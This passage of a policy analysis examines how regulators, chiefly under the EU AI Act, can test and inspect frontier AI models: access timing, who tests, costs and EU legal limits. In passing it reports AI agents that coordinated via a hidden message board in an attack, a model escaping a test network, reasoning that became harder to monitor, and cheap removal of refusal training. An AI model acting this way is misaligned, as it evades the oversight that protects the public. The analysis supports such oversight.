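| After an incident | What happened and why | Dangers that have not yet caused visible harm | None beforehand, but officials may suspend the model |

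Access before release is the easiest to organise, because the developer has a finished model and a planned release date. It also adds little delay if the testers work while the company completes its own checks. Its weakness is that the developer may already have used the model internally for a long time.

Testing a model before internal use would delay research more than testing it before release. Suppose a company trains three models a year, each with help from the one before, and officials need 20 working days with each model before staff may use it. The company would lose 12 weeks of research a year. A release test of the same length might not delay anything, because it could run while staff were already using the model. The extra delay makes sense for models that can do much of the work of building their successors, but it would be hard to justify for every minor update.

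Even this would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which started in an evaluation. Somebody has to run a new model for the first time to test it, and at that point officials would do better to inspect the test environment than the model. For instance, they could check whether supposedly isolated agents share a software repository.

Periodic inspections work best for detecting slow changes. The agents used their message board for six days in July, so an inspector who visited on one random day each quarter would have had about a one in fifteen chance of arriving while it was active. A later visit could have found the logs, but only after the damage was done. Investigations after an incident also come too late to prevent the damage, although officials then know what to look for. Investigators also need the model to still be available, so a power to investigate should come with a duty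 to preserve the model.

Outsiders have already examined a company's internal use of AI with the company's agreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator could read such evidence in confidence, but the public would still have to trust the regulator's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

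California may go further. On 18 November 2026, a state report prepared with expert advice recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also proposed emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI systems in designing their own successors. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

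### Developers in other countries

The AI Act applies to a provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Fortune names OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek among the companies the AI Office was preparing to monitor.

Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation, answers the AI Office's requests and cooperates with it. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the Office why. This gives officials a contact in the EU, but they still need the developer to provide access to a model that runs on servers outside the EU.

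The Commission's leverage therefore comes mostly from the developer's wish to do business in Europe. It calculates fines from worldwide turnover, but it can collect them most easily from a company with European offices, bank accounts or customers. A developer with none of these could ignore a fine, though the Commission could still try to restrict its service in the EU.

Before August 2026, European officials had to rely on persuasion. OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* took this offer as a sign of how dependent the regulators were. Anthropic declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA that spring, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that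 once the Commission's powers started, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

The law may not support that promise. If a developer neither supplies a model to anyone in the EU nor uses it there, the Commission will struggle to show that the model is on the EU market. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output "is used in the Union", but Article 92 concerns models, not systems. The phrase is also a much better fit for a report that a European client reads than for an attack on a European server.

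A developer that withholds a model from Europe can therefore avoid inspection there, even though the model can still harm Europeans. An agent running in the United States can attack a computer in Vienna whether or not it is available to customers in Austria. Lost European revenue gives the developer a good reason not to withhold the model for long, but a delay of a few months may be enough to avoid an official test while the model is new. American export restrictions could also force a delay that the developer does not want.

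A developer's home government has a much stronger position. California can subpoena a company in San Francisco whether or not it has released a model, and a state law on internal deployment could reach the offices where people use the model. For Europe and Britain, an agreement to share American test results might be worth more than a demand that a developer can avoid by staying out of their markets. But the US government would have to run good tests and be willing to share the results.

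### Models that anyone can download

Officials need no power of access to test an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights and anyone can download it, retrain it and read its activations. CAISI, for example, did not need an agreement to assess China's GLM-5.2. Thousands of independent researchers can do the same work, which gives open-weight models a kind of scrutiny that closed ones never get.

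Most of this scrutiny comes after the weights are released. The Commission could perhaps get European download sites to remove a model, but it could not delete the copies on private computers. A test before publication has to cover what others could train the model to do, because they can remove any safeguards the developer adds. The published weights do not include the training records or the developer's own test results, so officials may still need to demand these.

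The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The rules are less effective against people who modify a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Training the model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who makes the model dangerous this way would usually have no duty to test it.

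Proposals to restrict open weights meet strong industry resistance. When the Trump administration considered limits in July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter against them. Masnick (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not. Anthropic denied wanting a ban, but Masnick thought its conditions would remove most of what makes such models useful. According to Mills, the letter warned that restrictions would concentrate AI in too few hands. This is a serious objection to a ban but a weaker one to a short compulsory test. A test would still burden small developers, however, and would have little point if officials could never stop publication.

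European and US testing rules would not bind a developer that publishes its model's weights from a country with no testing law and does no business in Europe or the United States. European and US officials could still test the model on the day it was released and warn hospitals, banks and software companies about the attacks it made easier.

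## Who carries out the tests

Few people know how to bring out a frontier model's worst behaviour, and most of them work for developers or rely on developers for access. A legislature that makes testing compulsory therefore has to decide who will do it.

| Who tests | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | Who sees the results | How independence fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Their agency | Taxpayers | The agency and the ministers above it | Ministers want a particular answer, or the agency needs the company's goodwill |
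| Outside experts whom the regulator appoints | The regulator, usually with the experts' advice | The regulator | The regulator | Experts have worked for a developer or hope to |
| Private verifiers whom the developer hires | The verifier and the developer, within any official rules | The developer | The developer, then its board or the regulator | The verifier fears losing a client |
| Officials inside the company | The officials, often with the company's own tools | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | The officials, day by day | Officials come to share the company's view |

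### Government testers

There are only about five frontier laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with so few to test, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. A single government team that tests all the laboratories also learns to compare them, and it doesn't depend on them for business.

CAISI answers to political leaders. Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026) reports that the White House has asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, and that the centre had no head by 9 November 2026. Staff in that position may hesitate to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous or that a disfavoured company's model is safe.

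A government tester without legal powers can also lose its access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, which is a clearer case of lost access than the one MPs complained about in 2024. The reason is not public. Two months earlier, the institute had run the tests in which Mythos 5 acted against real targets. The two events may be unrelated, but an institute that depends on a developer's consent has reason to wonder whether its findings affected its access.

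The EU has few people to use its legal powers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly one person for each company that received the Commission's questions in August. The 38 extra people whom Fortune mentions would roughly double the unit if they all joined it. Recruitment was already difficult in the autumn of 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The article reported that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 staff in the safety and compliance units alone.

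UK AISI has far more resources. In 2025 it reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That would have roughly matched UK AISI's funding.

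### What an evaluation costs

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used roughly $400,000 in computing credits during the six days its three investigators spent at OpenAI, or about $22,000 per person per day. That is far more than an investigator's pay, and it covered only the reading of records. An agency with $10 million a year would spend its entire budget on computing for 25 such investigations, leaving nothing for salaries.

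Testing a new model takes a lot of staff time. Suppose that a separate team of five tests for each of the four risks that Europe's Code of Practice always covers, which range from cyberattacks to loss of control, and that each team needs 20 working days. One model then takes 400 person-days. If half of the AI Office's 36 people tested models full-time for 220 days a year, they could complete about ten evaluations a year. The other half would read the providers' reports, draft decisions and answer the lawyers. Ten evaluations might cover the main releases of the largest developers, but not every new version.

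This estimate assumes that the tests already exist. Building a realistic practice network, or finding biologists who can judge whether a model's advice would work, can take longer than running the test.

An investigator who relies on free computing power from the company, as METR did, has another reason to stay on good terms with it. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation specifies who pays for computing in an official evaluation. A provider that must answer 1,000 calls a minute will presumably pay to run its own model. The Commission still needs computers to analyse the transcripts, and it would do better to use its own, because a provider that hosts the analysis could learn what the testers are looking for.

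### The EU's rules for outside experts

The Commission can make up for its shortage of staff by appointing independent experts to test models on its behalf. These experts must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel: expertise in AI, independence from providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

Article 4 of the European Commission's implementing regulation gives the Commission three ways to choose experts. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and use the replies to build a standing list, from which it can later pick experts without a new procedure. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can buy the work through the EU's ordinary procurement rules. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, already leads a consortium helping the EU with related work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according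 to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

A standing list would save the most time in an emergency if the Commission draws it up beforehand. Direct appointment from the panel is also quick. However, the panel can raise the alert that leads to an evaluation, and Articles 3 and 4 do not stop the Commission from choosing a member who supported the alert to run the test. That member may know the problem better than anyone, but may also want the test to confirm the alert.

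Under Article 3, the Commission must take several factors into account when it judges whether an expert is independent of providers:

- whether the expert and a provider share ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources
- whether the expert has carried out evaluations for the Commission before
- whether the expert has had contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation

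The factor about earlier evaluations is puzzling, and the regulation does not specify whether they count for or against an expert. A person who regularly works for the Commission may come to depend on it, but that has little to do with independence from providers. Earlier work could even count in the expert's favour, since the Commission has already vetted that person.

None of these factors automatically disqualifies anyone. This flexibility is probably unavoidable for now, because the most experienced outside testers, such as METR and Apollo, gained their experience through arrangements with developers. A strict ban on recent ties would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

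Each appointed expert must make a declaration of interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The provider can send "reasoned observations" if it thinks that an expert does not meet the criteria. But the objection alone gives the Commission grounds to end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the point. (The clause refers to observations under paragraph 4, although the right to object is in paragraph 5, which looks like a drafting slip.)

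Corvane, the invented developer, complained that one of the experts testing its model had recently worked for a competitor. If that job ended within the past 12 months, the Commission has to consider it. The Commission can still keep the expert, and Corvane would struggle to meet the standard of proof. This high standard prevents a provider from delaying a test by objecting to one expert after another, but it also means that an expert with a moderate conflict of interest will usually stay.

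### What changed after the draft

In April 2026, when the regulation was still a draft, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, had asked for stricter rules on experts' conflicts of interest (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*). The European Medicines Agency excludes experts who have worked for a drug company in the past three years. The EU's food safety agency requires experts to declare their interests from the past five years, including research funding and investments. Both agencies publish the declarations. The draft on AI experts looked back only 12 months and concentrated on formal contracts, so it could miss research grants, seats on advisory boards and access to computing.

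Uuk nevertheless wanted the Commission to ignore experts' past ties to developers until 2 August 2028, as long as they had no current ones. Qualified people are so scarce that hiring from the industry is the quickest way to build up a body of public testers. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. Ties from one to three years back would count only if they were with the company under evaluation, and even then would not necessarily disqualify the expert. Both before and after that date, experts would have to wait 12 months after an appointment before taking a job with a provider.

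The final text adopted some of Uuk's proposals. According to Uuk, the draft did not require experts to declare conflicts of interest, and Article 3 now does. Uuk described the review of past contracts as covering the preceding 12 months, but the final text says "at least" 12, so the Commission may look further back. Uuk wanted the Commission to be required to remove an expert whose independence was compromised. The final text lets it do so if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on that independence.

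Most of the other requests were not met. Articles 2 to 4 do not set a length for evaluations, require the Commission to publish even a summary of the results, or mention versions of a model without safeguards. They also leave out the 12-month wait before an expert can join a provider, which seems the most serious omission. The Commission can see an expert's past jobs on a CV but can't see whether the expert hopes to work for a provider later, and AI companies can pay far more than the Commission.

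Publication also matters because, if only the Commission and perhaps the provider see a result, nobody else can notice that an expert was lenient or that officials ignored a stricter one.

### Auditors whom the developer pays

Private verification shifts both the work and the cost to the industry. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on it, and the companies that signed September's voluntary accord have until the end of December to hire auditors.

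Miles Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its models and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep access to information that the company does not publish. The paper proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how demanding an audit was. Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time at the lowest level and check the company continuously at the highest, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues suggest the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

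The levels are useful because "independently audited" can describe very different audits. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI would probably rank near the bottom, although it was among the most revealing outside investigations of the year.

An auditor that displeases a developer may lose its business. Anthropic's draft bill only partly addresses this. According to Bot Mutiny, the bill bans payments that depend on the results. This prevents a bonus for a good report but does not stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse than in financial auditing, where a large firm has thousands of clients. If three auditors shared five developers, losing one client could cost an auditor half of its income or more.

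There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

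Measuring whether a model would help with a cyberattack is harder than measuring smoke, so a second inspector may be unable to show that an AI auditor was wrong. But the reforms would still transfer well. A regulator could assign verifiers to developers, pay them from a levy and rerun a sample of their tests. New York already charges large developers for a share of its supervisor's costs, so a levy would have some precedent.

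Licensing also gives officials some control over auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary in the Commerce Department license and oversee the verification organisations. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for doing so. The threat of losing a licence should deter auditors from approving whatever they see. However, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary, so an administration that disliked a developer could pressure that developer's auditor, and the political risk of government testing would remain.

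Even a fully independent auditor may have to apply the company's own standards. Martino Lena makes this point about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released despite reporting that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. More experts would not settle whether that was acceptable, because they would still be judging the company by criteria it had chosen. This applies especially to September's accord, under which an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had followed a weak policy.

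### Officials inside the laboratory

Hungary wants the EU to go further than occasional tests. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. They could join a developer's work while a model was still being developed or tested, assess the risks, and slow or stop development if they considered the model dangerous. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea again on 1 December at a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers. He pointed to similar suggestions from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but said that companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

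The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside American companies but leave any decision to block a release to the Commerce Secretary. Hungary's experts, by contrast, could apparently intervene themselves. The American arrangement seems better, because engineers will say more to a resident official who can only report a problem than to one who can immediately cancel their project. The drawback is delay, since the evaluator has to persuade someone in Washington who has never seen the system.

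The United States also has an advantage because most of the laboratories are there. A European team could hardly move into a company's San Francisco office without the consent of the company, and perhaps of the American government. Tanács has called for the EU to seek an international agreement on safe AI development, which would be the natural way to get that consent. Without an agreement, FAST might be able to work only inside European developers, which are not the ones that most worry the Commission.

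Testers based at a company would learn things that visiting testers miss. METR, for example, needed a third visit to identify one of the main organisers among the Hugging Face agents. A tester who worked at OpenAI every day could have followed the agents' experiments from the beginning and would have known whom to ask. Still, OpenAI's own staff were there the whole time and did not prevent the break-in, so a resident tester would also have to be looking in the right place.

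The standard worry is that resident evaluators come to see things as the company does, because they eat with its engineers, depend on them for explanations and hear every day why a particular risk is under control. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks after the financial crisis and found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks. No bribery was necessary, because an examiner who needs information from a bank every week finds it hard to be disagreeable. The same would be true of an AI evaluator who needs an engineer to explain an unfamiliar training method. The evaluator may also be hoping for a job at the company.

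The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and normally limits them to seven years at one site. Seven years would be far too long in a laboratory that replaces its models every few months, but an evaluator who left after six months would spend much of that time learning how the company works. A year or two may be a reasonable compromise, especially if a separate team at the agency reruns some of the evaluator's tests and the evaluator cannot go to work for the company immediately afterwards.

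Residents also require many staff. Placing four at each of five laboratories would take 20 people, more than half of the AI Office's 36-person unit, and the agency would need others in training to replace them.

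## Limits in European law

A provider that receives a decision requiring access to its model can comply, refuse and risk a fine, or ask the EU courts to annul the decision. No court has yet ruled on Article 92 of the AI Act, because the Commission has not announced an access decision. Judges would probably borrow from competition law, where companies have spent decades challenging the Commission's demands for information.

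### Must the Commission try an API first?

EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. A measure must be capable of achieving its aim, be the least burdensome option that would work, and not be excessively burdensome for what it achieves.

The European Commission's implementing regulation summarises Article 92 as allowing access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This is more persuasively read as giving officials a choice than as requiring them to try an API before they ask for deeper access, although a provider could argue that the word "further" creates such an order. The word "or" suggests a choice, and the regulation lists model weights and hosting infrastructure next to APIs without ranking them. The Act's drafters also stated an order explicitly where they wanted one, by letting the Commission evaluate a model to check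 compliance only if the information it requested under Article 91 was insufficient. A provider facing a compliance check can therefore insist that the Commission explain what its documents lacked, but a provider under investigation for systemic risk can't, because the Act attaches no such condition to that ground.

Proportionality requires the Commission to compare the options, even if it does not have to try each in turn. A provider has its best objection when the Commission demands a copy of the weights but testers could do the same work on the provider's own machines.

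The leading modern case on broad demands is Meta v Commission (T-451/20). In 2019, while investigating how Facebook used data and ran its Marketplace service, the Commission asked for categories of internal documents, and Meta sent only a handful. The Commission then ordered Meta to search employees' files for set terms, and after months of argument cut the number of employees from 58 to three (Alessi, *T-451/20*, 2026). The terms included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", and the Commission threatened a daily fine of €8 million (The Irish Times, *Meta loses court battle with European Commission*, 2023). Meta argued that such common phrases were bound to capture irrelevant and private documents.

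The General Court, which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, dismissed Meta's case on 24 May 2023. It asked whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it establish an infringement. The Commission did not have to justify each search term. The court reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged, and explained that if some of them were annulled, Meta would still have to search for the others.

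The Commission would easily meet this test in an AI case after a well-documented incident. A provider would also have to challenge each part of an access decision separately. If it persuaded the court that the demand for weights went too far, it would still have to give access to the API, the source code and anything else the decision listed. Meta disputes this approach in its appeal, arguing that the General Court wrongly refused to assess the necessity of the request as a whole (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-496/23 P*, 2024).

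In February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed dismissing Meta's appeals. According to the court's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026), he thought the Commission had some discretion in choosing how to investigate and that judges could not measure necessity by quantity alone. His opinion does not bind the court, which had apparently not ruled by early December.

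An AI developer asked for its model weights would have a stronger objection than Meta had. Handing over irrelevant documents took up Meta's time and intruded on some of its employees' privacy, whereas a leak of the weights could deprive the developer of its main asset and give criminals a dangerous model. Judges would have to count that risk as part of the burden, so the ruling supports a demand for test logs much more strongly than a demand for weights.

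A provider could also challenge the Commission's reasons. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission demand for information from the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the explanation was too vague for an investigation that was already well advanced. An access decision that merely mentioned "systemic risk" might be annulled on the same ground, but one that described an incident and the question the test should answer probably would not. Even after an annulment, the Commission can adopt a new decision with better reasons, so the provider may gain only a delay.

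Before the Commission adopted the access rules, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that the reference to "all levels of access granted to employees" was an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" (PPC Land, 2026). The objection is fair, because a small company where every engineer can download the weights could face a broader demand than a large one that restricts them to a few people. The final text keeps the phrase but also requires access to suit the objectives of the evaluation, so officials cannot demand a level of access merely because an employee has it.

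### Is testing a model like reading a document or asking a question?

Companies under investigation in the EU have a narrow privilege against self-incrimination, which comes from a 1989 price-fixing case, *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*. The Commission had asked Orkem to describe every step that anyone had considered or taken to support certain price initiatives. The Court of Justice saw this as an attempt to make the company admit its part in the scheme, and held that the Commission may not compel answers that might amount to admitting an infringement it has to prove.

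The privilege does not go much further than this. In *Case 27/88* (1989), a companion judgment given the same day, the Court of Justice refused to recognise a general right for companies not to give evidence against themselves. The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, took the same position in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001). Companies must answer purely factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if the answers or documents help to prove a case against them.

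A model is more like an existing document, because its weights exist before the Commission asks for them and nobody at the company writes the answers it gives in a test. The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in Saunders v United Kingdom (1996). It held that the privilege against self-incrimination protects a suspect's choice to stay silent but does not cover things that exist regardless of that choice, such as a blood sample. Running a model produces new information, but so does analysing a blood sample.

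A provider could reply that a model, unlike blood, can answer questions. Suppose Corvane, the invented developer, has trained its coding agent on internal files. An official tester asks the agent whether the company skipped its cyber tests, and the agent answers yes. The answer would be embarrassing, but it is not a statement by the company and might well be false. A court should worry more about whether the answer is reliable than about whether the privilege covers it.

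The argument is somewhat stronger when the Commission needs the provider's staff to do more than give it access to the model. An engineer can be asked what a log entry means as a matter of fact, but a question about why Corvane considered its inadequate testing acceptable assumes a breach and invites the engineer to confirm it. An order to build a version without refusal training would require work but no admission, so Corvane would do better to argue that Article 92 covers only access.

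The privilege is therefore more useful against information requests than against model tests. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced. Neither company could use Orkem to avoid that question, because it is one of fact, but either could probably refuse to list the incidents that resulted from its own breach of Article 55.

### Servers, offices and unannounced visits

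Entering a company's premises is more intrusive than asking it for information, and EU courts have developed separate safeguards for it. The Court of Justice held in *Hoechst v Commission* (1989) that the right to the inviolability of the home did not cover business premises, but that companies were still protected against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. In *Roquette Frères* (Case C-94/00, 2002), it explained that when officials need force to enter, a national judge checks that the force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask the Commission for explanations but cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary. By then the European Court of Human Rights had extended some protection of the home to company offices, so the narrow reading of that right in *Hoechst* is no longer reliable.

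The implementing regulation lets the Commission request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. Officials who use this power can't break in, seal a room or call the police. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it but can't force access. These limits weaken the objection a provider might raise, that the power amounts to an inspection because officials could search its servers much as they would search an office. In Meta's case, the General Court also refused to judge an information request by the rules for inspections.

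The argument still has some force because a provider that answers a request for documents sees each document before handing it over, but it may not see what officials look at on its servers, especially if the Commission has ordered it to switch off logging. Those servers may also hold customers' private conversations. The provider could reasonably ask the Commission to access only the machines and records that the test requires, and a court would probably take that request more seriously than an objection to any server access.

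Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, which govern investigations of general-purpose models, contain no power to enter a model provider's premises. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the AI Office inspection powers over certain AI systems. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot or coding agent. Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and a national authority can call the police if someone obstructs them. The amendment repeats the Roquette Frères test for the national judge almost word for word.

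The AI Office can apparently visit companies unannounced. The amendment gives it powers from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which governs official checks on products and allows unannounced on-site inspections. The Office must notify the company when it formally opens an investigation of a system, but it can use its powers before then.

These inspections must concern the rules for systems, which do not include the duty to test a model for systemic risk. Competition law suggests that it would be legally risky for officials to enter an office over a chatbot and look for evidence about the model underneath. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled two decisions to inspect Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had briefed its inspectors about a separate suspicion before an earlier search, and they had found documents about it. Evidence about a model would be much safer to use if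 officials found it by chance.

The power also applies only within the EU. Officials could use it at a developer's office in Dublin, where they might find correspondence and sales records, but not at the San Francisco office where the engineers work.

### Can an implementing regulation keep a model off the market?

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one based on a first look at the evidence.

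This power is remarkable for an implementing regulation, which the Commission itself adopts to fill in the details of a law passed by the European Parliament and the member states. No court has ruled on whether the AI Act authorises the power. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) and PPC Land both described it when the regulation was still a draft, but neither questioned its legal basis. The arguments below are therefore inferences from the texts and older cases, not settled law.

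The best argument for the Commission comes from competition law. In Camera Care, a 1980 case, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to order interim measures although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The court reasoned that the power to end an infringement would be ineffective if companies could do irreparable harm before the final decision. Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. On this view, Article 5(3) only lets the Commission take the same kinds of measures sooner, when a dangerous model could do harm within days.

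Several things count against this. The implementing regulation cites as its legal basis Article 92(6), on how the Commission evaluates models, and Article 101(6), on proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither is an obvious source of a power to ban a model, and Article 5(3) applies before fine proceedings begin. The regulation's recitals do not explain why the power is there.

Camera Care also has a limit that may prevent the Commission from relying on it here. In a 1984 case about Ford, the Court of Justice annulled an interim measure because it went beyond what the Commission could order in its final decision. Proceedings under Article 101 end in a fine, not a ban, so a temporary ban would go beyond their final result. The Commission could reply that it intends to impose a restriction under Article 93 as its final measure, but the regulation does not cite Article 93 as a legal basis.

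The EU's legislators have also granted this power explicitly when they wanted the Commission to have it. The current competition regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act all contain rules on interim measures. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has none, and the July amendment rewrote the AI Office's powers over systems without adding any for models. In a 2014 case, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it, even on minor points, and a power to take a product off the market seems to go well beyond adding detail.

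The Commission probably cannot use Article 5(3) alone to keep a model off the market. The member states' committee gave a favourable opinion on the implementing regulation, which helps politically but cannot supply a power missing from the Act. Even if the power is valid, it may be hard to enforce, because Article 101 provides fines for disobeying a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures under the implementing regulation.

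In an emergency, the Commission would have a stronger legal basis for a restriction under Article 93 than for an order under Article 5(3). A provider challenging an Article 5(3) order could argue that Article 5(3) itself is unlawful. EU law allows this argument even after the two-month period for challenging a regulation directly has ended.

### What the provider can say and see

Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the 2019 market surveillance regulation, with any necessary adaptations. Officials must give exact grounds for a decision and tell the provider how to challenge it. Before deciding, they must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment. If the matter is too urgent to wait, they can decide first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the decision promptly.

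A decision demanding access may not require such a hearing. The provider has the better argument on the wording that it does, because Article 18 refers to any "measure, decision or order". But the Commission could argue that the decision is only an investigative step, and that advance notice would let a provider tidy up its records or alter the model. In Corvane's case, a hearing could add up to two weeks to the fastest timetable, unless the Commission held it while consulting the AI Board.

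AI & Partners complained that a provider could not contest the terms of access before it had to comply, and suggested that this might breach the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. A hearing would address much of this complaint, and a provider can also ask a court to suspend the decision. The complaint would be stronger if the Commission claimed urgency and set a deadline too short for a judge to consider the case first.

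At this stage the provider has no right to see the Commission's file, because that right begins only after the Commission has sent preliminary findings that may lead to a fine. Corvane would therefore have to contest the access decision knowing only as much of the evidence as the decision described.

A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft that CMS described. The provider receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but may not tell the provider what it contains. They have one week to ask for a version they can share. Internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel are not disclosed. These may include much of the discussion behind an alert.

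If the Commission's testing finds that Corvane's agent escaped in 9 of 300 runs, Corvane needs the transcripts to check whether the practice network was realistic. The Commission may want to keep the test questions secret so it can reuse them. Outside experts could examine the transcripts and the questions, but they might struggle to explain a technical mistake without help from the engineers who built the agent. If the Commission withheld the transcripts even from the experts, Corvane would have a good argument that it could not defend itself.

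### Going to court

A provider has two months to challenge an access decision before the General Court. The court would probably reject an argument by the Commission that the decision is only a preparatory step and that the provider should wait for a fine. In February 2026, the Court of Justice allowed WhatsApp to challenge a binding decision by the EU's data protection board, although that decision was one stage of a longer procedure (MediaLaws, *Judicial Review in Diagonal Composite Procedures after Case C-97/23*). An access decision also binds the provider immediately. The provider probably could not challenge a panel alert or an invitation to a structured dialogue separately, because neither has that effect.

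The courts do annul Commission decisions about technology companies, but a case can take longer than most frontier models stay at the frontier. De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation* reports that in June 2026 the General Court annulled the Commission's designation of Meta's Marketplace as a service subject to the Digital Markets Act, while upholding the designations of Facebook and Messenger. Meta had filed that case in 2023. Its challenge to the document requests took almost three years in the General Court, and its appeal, filed in August 2023, appears to be pending still.

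A provider that brings a challenge must still give access while the case is pending, unless a judge suspends that duty. To get a suspension, the provider has to show that its case has some merit, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. The time limit for a fine also stops running while the case is pending, so the provider cannot run it out by suing.

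Meta's case shows how this might work for an AI developer. Meta applied for interim relief in July 2020, and the president of the General Court suspended the document requests while considering the application. Alessi notes that Meta handed over nearly a million documents in August anyway. In October the president refused a longer suspension but adopted the Commission's proposal for a virtual data room, where Meta could disclose sensitive personal documents under tighter controls.

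A provider that asked for a suspension might therefore gain about three months, which is a long time when officials want to test a new model. The provider would have trouble showing that API access would cause irreparable harm, because it could cut off the connection if it won. EU judges have also reasoned that the Commission may not use evidence it obtained under an annulled decision. An order to hand over a copy of the weights is probably the best case for a suspension, since no judgment can undo a leak. Even then, a judge might instead follow the example of the data-room compromise and order the tests to go ahead on the provider's own machines.

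## Limits in American law

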